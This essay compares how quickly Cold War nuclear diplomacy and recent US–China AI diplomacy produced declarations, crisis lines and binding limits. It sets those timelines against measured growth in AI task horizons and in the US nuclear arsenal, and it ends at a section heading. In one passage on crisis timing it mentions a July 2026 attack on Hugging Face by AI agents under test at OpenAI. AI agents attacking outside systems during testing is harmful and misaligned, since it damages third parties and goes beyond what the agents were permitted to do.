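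The Incidents at Sea agreement came out of separate talks between the American and Soviet navies, whose ships and aircraft had been harassing each other at close range. The United States proposed the talks in 1968, and the delegations first met in October 1971. They agreed on rules for keeping clear of each other's ships, on warning signals and on a yearly review. The two governments signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972, about seven months after the formal talks began.

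The next day President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the SALT I agreements, 921 days after the talks opened. One was a treaty of unlimited duration that restricted missile defences. The other froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years, with satellites to check compliance. Both came into force on 3 October. In August, Congressman Clement Zablocki wrote in the foreword to Wu's study that the agreements had set limits "at least for a time". The agreements took 2.5 years from the first session to signing, or 5.3 years from Johnson's proposal.

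### Nine agreements, three start dates

The table shows how many years each agreement came after Hiroshima, after the first Soviet test and after the start of its own negotiation. The last column lists the event used to mark that start.

| Agreement | From Hiroshima | From first Soviet test | From opening | Opening event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA statute | 11.2 | 7.2 | 2.9 | Eisenhower's proposal, December 1953 |
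| Antarctic Treaty | 14.3 | 10.3 | 1.6 | Eisenhower's invitation, May 1958 |
| Hotline memorandum | 17.9 | 13.8 | 0.5 | American working paper, December 1962 |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | 18.0 | 13.9 | 5.1 | Experts' conference, July 1958 |
| Outer Space Treaty | 21.5 | 17.4 | 0.6 | Two draft treaties, June 1966 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 22.9 | 18.8 | 2.9 | American draft, August 1965 |
| Accident-measures agreement | 26.1 | 22.1 | 1.9 | SALT opens, November 1969 |
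| Incidents at Sea agreement | 26.8 | 22.7 | 0.6 | Navies meet, October 1971 |
| SALT I | 26.8 | 22.7 | 2.5 | SALT opens, November 1969 |

The median lag for the nine agreements is 21.5 years from Hiroshima, 17.4 from the first Soviet test and 1.9 from the opening of talks. The test ban's rank changes most with the starting point. It took the longest to negotiate but is the fourth quickest counting from 1945.

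With a fixed start date, the lags only put agreements in date order. Every figure in the second column is 4.1 years shorter than the one beside it, whatever the negotiators did. Nobody was negotiating SALT I for most of its 26.8-year lag, so the figure doesn't show that its negotiators were slow. Counting from Hiroshima is useful mainly for the first agreement of each kind. The first binding agreement on atomic energy came 11.2 years after Hiroshima, the first direct line between the United States and the Soviet Union 17.9 years after, and the first limits on their own long-range missiles 26.8 years after.

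Counting from the opening of talks, by contrast, can understate how long an agreement took. Governments often open formal talks when they already expect to agree, as Washington and Moscow did when they submitted their space treaties on the same day. A short negotiation may therefore follow many years in which neither side saw any point in starting one. For the accident-measures agreement, however, this count is somewhat too high, because the delegations took up accidents only after SALT had begun.

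The median of 1.9 years also covers only successful talks. The Baruch negotiations ran for 3.1 years and would have been the second longest in the table if they had succeeded. Experts met in Geneva in July 1958 to prepare for a ban on all nuclear tests, but no such treaty opened for signature until September 1996, 38 years later.

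## The two records side by side

Almost anything governments have done on AI looks quick next to the median Cold War agreement, which came 21.5 years after Hiroshima. AI diplomacy is only about four years old, even counting from ChatGPT's release. Comparing steps at the same level of commitment gives a more mixed result, because the nuclear powers took low-commitment steps quickly and higher-commitment ones slowly.

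The table gives lags in years. The nuclear lags start from Hiroshima (6 August 1945) and from the first Soviet test (29 August 1949). The AI lags start from the release of ChatGPT (30 November 2022) and from the close of the Bletchley summit (2 November 2023). "Open" marks a step that governments had not taken by 4 December 2026, and the table also gives the time elapsed by then. "Before" marks a step taken before the start date.

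| Level and type of step | Nuclear step | From Hiroshima | From Soviet test | AI step | From ChatGPT | From Bletchley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, US and its main rival meet | Moscow, December 1945 | 0.4 | Before | Geneva, May 2024 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2, several governments agree a statement | US, UK and Canada, November 1945 | 0.3 | Before | Bletchley declaration, November 2023 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 3, UN body agreed | Atomic Energy Commission, January 1946 | 0.5 | Before | Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
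| 4, UN body operating | Commission opens, June 1946 | 0.9 | Before | Global Dialogue, July 2026 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| 3, rivals agree a crisis line | Hotline memorandum, June 1963 | 17.9 | 13.8 | Incident channel, September 2026 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| 4, crisis line operating | Hotline, August 1963 | 18.1 | 14.0 | None | Open, 4.0 | Open, 3.1 |
| 5, any binding agreement | IAEA statute, October 1956 | 11.2 | 7.2 | Council of Europe convention, September 2024 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
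| 5, binding limit between rivals | Limited Test Ban Treaty, August 1963 | 18.0 | 13.9 | None | Open, 4.0 | Open, 3.1 |
| 6, rivals limit their own arsenals, with verification | SALT I, May 1972 | 26.8 | 22.7 | None | Open, 4.0 | Open, 3.1 |

Nuclear diplomacy was quicker in each of the first four rows, counting from Hiroshima and from ChatGPT's release. The United States, Britain and Canada issued their declaration 101 days after Hiroshima, while the Bletchley declaration came 337 days after ChatGPT. The UN's atomic commission was at work within ten months, but the Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met more than three and a half years after ChatGPT. One likely reason is that in 1945 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had just won a war together and their foreign ministers were still meeting regularly, whereas the United States and China had no such regular meetings in 2022.

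AI diplomacy produced a crisis line 3 years 10 months after ChatGPT's release, compared with 17 years 10 months after Hiroshima for early Cold War arms control. It also produced a binding agreement of any kind sooner, but that comparison overstates its progress because the Soviet Union was among the states that approved the IAEA statute, whereas China took no part in writing the Council of Europe's AI convention and cannot yet join it.

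The open intervals do not show that AI diplomacy is slower. In August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, Washington and Moscow also had no direct line and no binding limits. AI diplomacy would be slower to reach a binding limit between the rivals only if more than 18 years passed after ChatGPT's release without one.

### Thirty-seven months after the first big initiative

The first major international initiative came at almost the same point in both eras. The Baruch Plan came 312 days after Hiroshima, and Bletchley came 337 days after ChatGPT, so the two records can be compared from those dates. By 4 December 2026, 1,128 days had passed since Bletchley. The same number of days after the Baruch Plan was 16 July 1949, thirteen days before the UN commission voted to give up.

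In July 1949 the United States and the Soviet Union had no separate talks on atomic weapons, and their only joint forum on the subject was about to close. In December 2026 the American and Chinese presidents were preparing for their fourth meeting of the year, their officials had an agreed dialogue on AI, and the summits and UN bodies had further sessions planned. AI diplomacy is clearly ahead in the number of working forums.

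The diplomats of 1949 had negotiated in much more depth, but they failed because they could not agree on ownership, inspection and the veto. American and Chinese officials have not yet proposed anything comparable, so their talks may survive partly because they have not had to settle anything difficult.

The two dates also differ in who had the technology. In July 1949 only the United States had the bomb. The Soviet Union tested one six weeks later, though American intelligence had thought mid-1953 the most probable date. China already has advanced AI models, so December 2026 resembles the years after the Soviet test more than the years before it. The date 1,128 days after that test was 30 September 1952, in the middle of the seven-year gap between the commission's failure and the IAEA statute. AI diplomacy has done more than nuclear diplomacy had by either July 1949 or September 1952.

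American confidence is a more uncomfortable parallel. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Bessent saying the Chinese are "probably many years behind" in building their own chips. He may be right about chips, but a government that expects a long lead has less reason to accept limits, and the 1949 American estimate of when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb was wrong by nearly four years.

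### Are the paired steps alike?

Comparing the lags means little if the steps required different things of governments. The clearest mismatch is between the Baruch Plan, an ambitious proposal for international ownership that failed, and the Bletchley declaration, a modest text that 28 countries accepted.

The declaration of November 1945 is a closer match for Bletchley, because it also set out a shared concern without creating an institution. The nuclear powers took 101 days to reach their declaration and the AI powers 337, more than three times as long, whereas in the usual comparison they take about the same time. The match still isn't exact, since the three governments of 1945 were close allies and Bletchley included China.

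The Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for a world authority over atomic energy, has no counterpart in the AI record. Neither Washington nor Beijing has proposed international ownership of the most capable AI systems, and the present American government would almost certainly reject the idea. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

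The hotline and the incident channel look more alike, because both are confidence-building measures. But the 1963 hotline memorandum had an annex specifying the equipment, route and costs, whereas the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) has a single sentence on the channel, recording the agreement to set it up. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* reports that Beijing did not comment immediately, though it later published a matching commitment.

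Whether the September announcement was an agreement depends on how strictly one uses the word. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) describes the Washington summit as ending without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand. It was written before the White House published its fact sheet, but that description still holds because there was no signed text afterwards either. The position had not changed much nearly seven weeks later. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports Bessent saying on 10 November that the two sides had agreed to establish the channel, which he spoke of as still to come.

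The channel's closest Cold War equivalent therefore falls between the American working paper of December 1962, which proposed a direct link, and the memorandum of June 1963, which specified one. Dating the nuclear step to the working paper would shorten its lag only from 17.9 years to 17.4, still far longer than the 3.8 years for AI.

The two lines also differ in purpose, since the incident channel is meant to carry notices of particular events rather than messages between leaders. The 1971 accident-measures agreement is therefore a closer match. In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a research and campaign group, Al-Sayed (2026) says people often suggest a later model, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set these up in 1987, and the American and Russian centres still operate around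 the clock.

The choice between these models changes the result a good deal:

| Nuclear counterpart to the incident channel | Lag from Hiroshima, in years | Multiple of the AI lag from ChatGPT (3.8 years) |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | 17.9 | 4.7 |
| Accident-measures agreement, 1971 | 26.1 | 6.8 |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, 1987 | About 42 | About 11 |

AI diplomacy appears faster when compared with nuclear measures that are closer to it in function. This is partly because the officials who proposed an AI channel in 2026 had sixty years of hotlines and notification centres to imitate, while the negotiators of 1963 had to work out what a hotline should be. The AI proposal still came quickly, but its speed is a smaller achievement because the idea already existed.

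The Shenzhen pledge is harder to pair because its content exists only in Bessent's oral account. The nearest nuclear precedent is the testing moratorium that began in 1958, 13.2 years after Hiroshima, which three governments also observed without a joint text. The nuclear powers stopped testing, and each could detect most large explosions by the others, but nobody outside a military headquarters can see whether a human made a decision or merely approved a machine's recommendation. The matched table therefore omits the pledge, which could be listed only on one side's account.

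The 1963 test ban counts as a first binding limit, but it did not stop either superpower from developing weapons, and both went on testing underground. An AI agreement could meet the same standard while restraining little. If Washington and Beijing turned the Lima sentence on human control of nuclear use into a treaty, for instance, it would be a binding limit between the leading rivals, but it would restrict them less than the test ban did. The open interval for AI could therefore end quite suddenly without much change in either country's AI programme.

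### Moving the start date

ChatGPT is a convenient start for the AI clock because it made governments pay attention, but the clock could reasonably start earlier. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and began the present boom in deep learning, the method behind today's AI. In June 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the design most current language models use. The table shows the years from each start date to the three main steps in each record. The AI steps are the Bletchley declaration, the incident channel and a binding limit between the rivals. The nuclear steps are the Baruch Plan, the hotline memorandum and the Limited Test Ban Treaty.

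| Start date | First major initiative | Crisis line agreed | Binding limit between rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI: AlexNet, September 2012 | 11.1 | 14.0 | Open, 14.2 |
| AI: transformer, June 2017 | 6.4 | 9.3 | Open, 9.5 |
| AI: ChatGPT, November 2022 | 0.9 | 3.8 | Open, 4.0 |
| AI: Bletchley, November 2023 | 0 | 2.9 | Open, 3.1 |
| Nuclear: discovery of fission, December 1938 | 7.5 | 24.5 | 24.6 |
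| Nuclear: Hiroshima, August 1945 | 0.9 | 17.9 | 18.0 |
| Nuclear: first Soviet test, August 1949 | Before | 13.8 | 13.9 |

The choice of starting dates can make AI diplomacy look fast or slow. If the count starts at Bletchley for AI and at Hiroshima for nuclear weapons, the AI crisis line came in one-sixth of the time the nuclear one took. If it starts in 2012 for AI and at the Soviet test for nuclear weapons, the AI line took 14.0 years and the nuclear line 13.8, and AI diplomacy has also gone longer without a binding limit than nuclear diplomacy did. Neither pair of starting dates consists of events of the same kind.

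If the AI timeline starts with AlexNet, the nuclear timeline should start with the discovery of fission, the splitting of the atomic nucleus, in December 1938. On that basis, AI was still quicker to reach a crisis line, taking 14.0 years compared with 24.5 for nuclear weapons, a difference of less than a factor of two. AI was slower to reach its first major initiative, taking 11.1 years compared with 7.5, and war explains some of that difference. Fission became a weapon within seven years because governments funded a crash programme, and they could hardly negotiate controls on a secret project while it was under way.

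A comparison that dates AI from AlexNet in 2012 should also count the diplomacy that came before Bletchley. Governments began discussing autonomous weapons in 2013, so treating Bletchley as the first initiative leaves out a decade of talks. Including those talks makes AI diplomacy look quick to start but slow to produce results, since governments have now discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years without a binding rule.

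ChatGPT and Hiroshima are the best match among public shocks, but they differed greatly in force. Hiroshima showed what the weapon did to a city, while ChatGPT was a consumer product whose dangers people had to imagine. If governments act on demonstrated harm, one would expect them to have moved more slowly after ChatGPT, and they did so at the lower levels.

Counting from the Bletchley summit has a different problem. The summit was itself a diplomatic step, so the first initiative has a lag of zero, and it isn't comparable to the Soviet test. January 2025 is a better candidate for the moment a rival caught up. That month the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that rivalled the best American ones on many tests. The crisis line came 1.7 years after R1's release, compared with 13.8 years after the Soviet test. But Chinese companies had published strong models before R1,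 and no single release showed that a rival had caught up as clearly as the Soviet nuclear explosion did.

The two records can also be compared by how soon agreements followed a crisis. The Cuban missile crisis ended on 28 October 1962, and the hotline memorandum followed 235 days later. An article in Lawfare, a website on law and security, recalls that the Soviet embassy in Washington had relied on a messenger from the telegraph office, and its ambassador could only hope the messenger would not stop to chat on the way. Both the problem and its remedy were clear. For AI, the nearest event is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing, which the incident channel followed about two and a half months later. The attack can account for some of the urgency in September, but Trump and Xi had already agreed in May to hold a dialogue. Nor was it comparable to the missile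 crisis, since it killed nobody and did not set the two governments against each other.

In every like-with-like comparison in the table, AI diplomacy reached a crisis line sooner than nuclear diplomacy did, and it has not yet gone longer without a binding limit. The size of its lead varies from less than two to about eight, depending on the event chosen.

### Earlier lines between Washington and Beijing

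A comparison with Moscow leaves out China, the other party to the AI channel. The United States and China have agreed on several crisis lines before. The Washington Times (2020) listed a nuclear hotline and a "space hotline" for avoiding satellite collisions among those already in place.

China and the United States signed an agreement on a direct line between their presidents in April 1998, 33.5 years after China's first nuclear test in October 1964, though the United States did not recognise the government in Beijing for the first fourteen of those years. By this measure too, an AI channel within four years of ChatGPT's release is fast.

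The earlier lines are more useful for judging how long an agreed line takes to start working:

| Arrangement | Agreed in principle | Terms settled | In use | Time from agreement to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line between the presidents | October 1997 | April 1998 | May 1998 | About 7 months |
| Line between the defence ministries | November 2007 | February 2008 | April 2008 | About 5 months |
| Line for urgent cybercrime cases | September 2015 | 2016 | 2016 | Up to about a year |
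| AI incident channel | September 2026 | No public terms | Not by 4 December 2026 | Open, 70 days |

The AI channel has gone 70 days without a message, which is ordinary for these two governments. The 1963 hotline was working 71 days after Washington and Moscow signed the agreement, but that is a harsh standard because they had already settled the technical details. A fairer test would be whether the AI channel has published terms and a working line by spring 2027.

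The cyber understanding of 2015 is the closest precedent. Xi and President Barack Obama announced it in Washington on 25 September 2015, exactly eleven years before the AI channel and also during a state visit. Each said his government would not carry out or knowingly support online theft of trade secrets for commercial gain. They also promised regular talks between ministers and a line for urgent cases. Like the AI agreement, it appeared in parallel statements and was not backed by a treaty.

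The September 2015 cyber agreement between the United States and China came 16 months after Washington charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies. Beijing had responded to the charges by suspending a working group on cyber issues. The final bargaining took only a few weeks, after American officials let it be known that they were preparing sanctions ahead of Xi's visit. Ministers first met under the new arrangement 67 days after the announcement. So the two governments can move quickly when one has a specific complaint and the other wants a smooth summit.

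Security firms saw fewer Chinese break-ins at American companies afterward, but the decline had begun in 2014, before the presidents met, so the understanding can't be the only cause. In 2017 the first Trump administration replaced the ministerial talks with a new dialogue that met once. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise. The understanding took weeks to conclude and had largely lapsed within about three years. The commitment scale can't show the lapse because it records only new commitments.

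Beijing rarely uses its crisis links with Washington when a crisis begins, according to an article in War on the Rocks, a website on defence and foreign policy. In May 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's war over Kosovo, President Jiang Zemin did not speak to President Bill Clinton for several days, although a hotline between the two presidents had existed for a year. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Washington and Moscow, by contrast, used their hotline during the Six Day War of 1967 and over the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

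In an interview in the Institute for Security and Technology's *CATALINK China* (2024), Zhao says that Beijing usually favours private, direct communication when it is genuinely worried about escalation, and turns to intermediaries when it has no direct channel. If so, Chinese leaders who leave a call unanswered may still see a use in talking. They may have judged that the crisis was not dangerous enough to need a call, or that silence would put pressure on the Americans. Public evidence also overrepresents failures, because newspapers are less likely to report a call that quietly calmed a dispute than one that nobody answered.

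Silence could do more harm after an AI incident, when the affected country may need an answer to tell an accident from an attack. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of provisional recommendations, proposes addressing this with a voluntary channel limited to technical information, which the two sides would keep in use through regular exchanges outside emergencies. This is sensible because officials who exchange routine notices every month are more likely to answer in an emergency. But it would require Beijing to use the channel regularly, a habit that three decades of crisis lines have not produced.

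## How far AI and nuclear weapons advanced between diplomatic steps

American and Chinese officials first met in Geneva, then again in New York in September 2026. Over the 28 months between the meetings, AI systems became able to complete far longer tasks. Nuclear weapons also changed a great deal between early Cold War meetings. Both kinds of change can be measured in doublings.

### How METR measures a time horizon

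METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests what advanced AI models can do. To estimate a model's time horizon, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group hires specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks as fast as they can, and averages their successful times. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve that links the length of a task to the agent's chance of success:

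P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The agent's 80% time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/b), or a quarter of h if b is 1.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are how long a task would take a capable person new to the project, not how long the agent works alone. Someone who already knew the project would be faster, and agents usually finish several times faster than people. Success also varies between tasks of similar length, so an agent with a two-hour horizon does not have an even chance on every two-hour task. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

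METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the length of software tasks AI can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. After enlarging its set of tasks in January 2026, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. The newest estimate is in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that estimate as about 3.6 months. Four months is a reasonable middle value for recent years, and seven is a cautious one.

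### What the Epoch index adds

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines models' scores on many standard tests into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index estimates the tests' difficulty and the models' ability together, so it can compare models that took different tests. It covers more kinds of work than METR's tasks, but its points are harder to interpret. The scale has no meaningful zero, so a model with 167 points is not a third more capable than one with 126.

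Differences between scores are more useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb that about five index points corresponded to one doubling of the 80% time horizon among the models METR had measured. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, which by this rule is a doubling every 4.3 months. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on a Russian technology site, says that OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That would be a doubling every 3.7 months.

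A high score on Epoch's index does not guarantee useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own offices. None of them, including the two that lead the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### The best model at each meeting

The table gives the strongest model with a published reading near each US–China step.

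| Step | Model | 50% time horizon | Epoch index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | GPT-4, released in March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 125.8 |
| Geneva, May 2024 | GPT-4o, released the day before | – | 128.8 |
| Lima, November 2024 | o1, released 19 days later | About 40 minutes | About 142 |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | – |
| New York and Washington, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | About a working week | 167 |

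The horizon for o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, comes from Lee's *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). The last horizon became public only in November, after the September meetings.

The time horizon grew 274-fold in about three years, from 3.5 minutes to at least 16 hours. That is 8.1 doublings, or one every four and a half months, and the true pace may have been faster because 16 hours is a minimum. If a working week is 40 hours, Astra's horizon is 686 times GPT-4's, which makes 9.4 doublings in under three and a half years. The index rose by 41.2 points from GPT-4 to Astra, or 8.2 doublings by Naam's rule. The results are similar partly because the rule came from comparing the same two measures.

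The next table divides the whole period by diplomatic step, at a constant doubling time of four months or seven.

| Interval | Days | Doublings at four months | Doublings at seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside to Geneva | 181 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Geneva to Lima | 186 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Lima to Beijing | 545 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| Beijing to New York | 128 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| New York to Washington | 5 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
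| Washington to Shenzhen | 55 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

At either pace, half the doublings since Woodside fell in the eighteen months between Lima and Beijing, when the two governments took no diplomatic steps. Measurements from that period support the faster pace, as the time horizon rose from about 40 minutes to at least 16 hours, which is 24-fold or 4.6 doublings.

AI probably advanced less in the first interval than the table suggests. GPT-4o scored only three index points more than GPT-4, about 0.6 of a doubling by Naam's rule. So AI advanced little in the six months between promising talks and holding them, whereas it would have advanced much more during a six-month delay in 2026.

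Over the 28 months from Geneva to New York, a doubling time of four months gives seven doublings, or growth by a factor of about 130, while a doubling time of seven months gives four doublings, or a factor of 16. The index rose by 38.2 points over the same period, which suggests the higher figure.

These figures cover only models that companies had released or let outsiders measure. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research and reported on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October, so officials who met in September may have been judging the technology by outdated models. Outsiders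 can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### How far to trust the AI figures

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the set of tasks it used until the autumn. It can only place a model that fails some of the tasks, and few were left that the best models failed. Lee notes that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026 with an estimated horizon of 12 hours, ran from 5 hours to 66. That range spans 3.7 doublings, nearly as many as the gap between Lima and Beijing.

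The November update adds longer tasks, but according to Faisal, most of the times given for how long humans take to complete them are estimates. This was already a weakness in January, when METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks.

METR has also revised its past estimates of models' time horizons. In January 2026 it lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. This made the measured growth between GPT-4 and GPT-5 2.4 to 3.6 times larger, adding 1.3 to 1.9 doublings, although neither model had changed. In March METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. Errors of this size matter for the short intervals between meetings but not much for the whole period.

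A deeper problem is that some doublings may be easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Of the 8.1 doublings between GPT-4 and Mythos Preview, 3.1 lie below 30 minutes. The first year of US–China talks fell mostly in this easier range, and the five harder doublings came afterwards. But the Epoch index also rose by about 16 points from GPT-4 to o1, so the early gains were not just an effect of METR's scale.

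In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that we can learn almost nothing of substance from the measure, because the tasks are unrealistic and the people who set the human times were a small, biased sample. This is a serious objection to taking the 16-hour figure literally, but it matters less for counting doublings. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too, and the number of doublings between them would stay the same. The bias would distort the trend only if it differed between short and long tasks, which is possible now that METR has to estimate the human times for most long tasks.

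Real work is a harder test for AI agents than benchmarks are. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents succeeded at research tasks assigned by its staff. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve to the midpoints of those two groups gives a 50% horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, which is 1.4 doublings in seven months, or one every five months. The same calculation for 80% success gives about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, hardly any growth. Two points are weak evidence for a curve, and OpenAI cautions that staff may have changed what they asked agents to do, but the result fits Naam's complaint. He puts the 80% horizon on real tasks at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at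 OpenAI, while benchmark scores would imply horizons 41 and 33 times as long.

A gap of that size is about five doublings. A constant gap would affect only how capable AI is at a given date, not how fast it improves, but Naam argues that the gap is widening. If so, AI may have advanced much less at high reliability between the diplomatic steps than the table suggests.

A dangerous ability can go from absent to reliable between one model and the next, even while these general measures rise gradually. The UK's AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, GPT-6 Astra solved every run it finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts.

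### Warheads, yield and missiles, 1945–1963

The US government has declassified yearly figures for the number of its warheads and their combined explosive power. The table shows these figures alongside the main diplomatic events. A megaton is the energy released by a million tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 0.015 megatons.

| Event | US warheads | Combined yield, megatons | Doublings of warheads since previous row | Doublings of yield since previous row |
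|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima, 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | – | – |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| UN commission gives up, 1949 | 170 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| IAEA statute, 1956 | 3,692 | 9,189 | 4.4 | 11.1 |
| Test-ban talks open, 1958 | 7,345 | 17,304 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Hotline and test ban, 1963 | 28,133 | 15,977 | 1.9 | −0.1 |

The number of American warheads doubled 13.8 times in the 18 years between 1945 and 1963, or once every 16 months. Here too, the early doublings were easier, since going from two bombs to nine accounts for more than two of them. Counting from 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, the American arsenal doubled 7.4 times in 14 years, or once every 23 months. Outside estimates put the Soviet arsenal at roughly 4,000 warheads in 1963.

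The power of the largest explosion grew faster. The Bravo test of 28 February 1954 released 15 megatons, a thousand times the yield at Hiroshima. That is ten doublings in eight and a half years, or one every ten months. Most of the increase came in a single jump in November 1952, when the United States first tested a full-scale hydrogen bomb. It released 10.4 megatons, while the largest American bomb that relied on fission alone, tested two weeks later, released half a megaton. Bravo's designers had expected a yield of about 6 megatons.

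As with AI, these doublings overstate the growth in danger. The area a blast destroys grows roughly with the two-thirds power of its yield, so a thousandfold increase in yield destroys about a hundred times the area. The Soviet Union set off a 50-megaton bomb in October 1961, but neither side built many weapons of that size. The combined yield of the American stockpile peaked at about 20,500 megatons in 1960 and fell by almost half in a year as the military retired its biggest bombs, even though the number of warheads kept rising.

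By then the important change was in how the weapons were delivered. The Soviet Union flew the first intercontinental ballistic missile in August 1957. The United States had six such missiles at the end of 1959 and about 600 four years later, a doubling every seven months. A bomber took many hours to fly from one superpower to the other, while a missile took about thirty minutes. This loss of warning time was one of the best reasons for a hotline, but counts of warheads or megatons don't measure it.

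### Which technology outran its diplomacy by more

Nuclear weapons advanced faster than the diplomacy of their time. Between the first UN talks and the hotline, the American arsenal grew from 9 warheads to 28,133. The fastest periods of nuclear progress came surprisingly close to the pace of AI.

| Measure | Period | Doublings | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI time horizon, GPT-4 to Mythos Preview | 2023–2026 | At least 8.1 | At most 4.4 months |
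| Combined yield of US warheads | 1953–1956 | 7.0 | 5 months |
| US intercontinental missiles | 1959–1963 | 6.6 | 7 months |
| Largest explosion | 1945–1954 | 10.0 | 10 months |
| Number of US warheads | 1945–1963 | 13.8 | 16 months |

The second row shows the hydrogen bomb entering the arsenal. The arsenal's combined yield grew 126-fold, from 73 megatons in 1953 to 9,189 in 1956. Governments were negotiating the International Atomic Energy Agency, a deal on peaceful uses, in almost exactly those years. This period is the Cold War's closest match to the gap between Geneva and New York, when AI's time horizon grew by a factor of 16 to 130.

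The two technologies also went through fairly similar numbers of doublings before the rivals agreed on a crisis line. The number of American warheads doubled 13.8 times between Hiroshima and the hotline. The AI time horizon doubled 9.4 times between GPT-4 and the incident channel, or about 12 times if the count starts with GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, whose time horizon Lee puts at 30 seconds. Warheads also doubled more times if the count starts when the rival caught up, with 7.4 doublings after the first Soviet test, compared with about 5 for the time horizon after DeepSeek's R1, assuming each took four months. On this measure AI diplomacy has done slightly better than Cold War diplomacy, but its lead is far smaller than in calendar time. The lead could disappear, because nobody has a way to match a doubling of warheads to a doubling of task length.

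During early arms control, warheads went through about 0.8 of a doubling on average for each year of delay, while the AI time horizon now doubles about three times in a year. AI diplomats therefore have about a quarter of the time their predecessors had for the same amount of growth, unless real-world ability is growing as slowly as Naam believes.

Nuclear growth also slowed before the superpowers limited their main forces. The American stockpile grew only another 11% after 1963, to a peak of 31,255 warheads in 1967, and had fallen to about 26,500 when Nixon and Brezhnev signed SALT I in 1972. The SALT negotiators were trying to cap missile launchers, whose number the United States had already stopped increasing. The AI time horizon has not yet begun to level off, as far as METR can still measure it.

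## Whether Cold War waiting times fit the forecasts for AI

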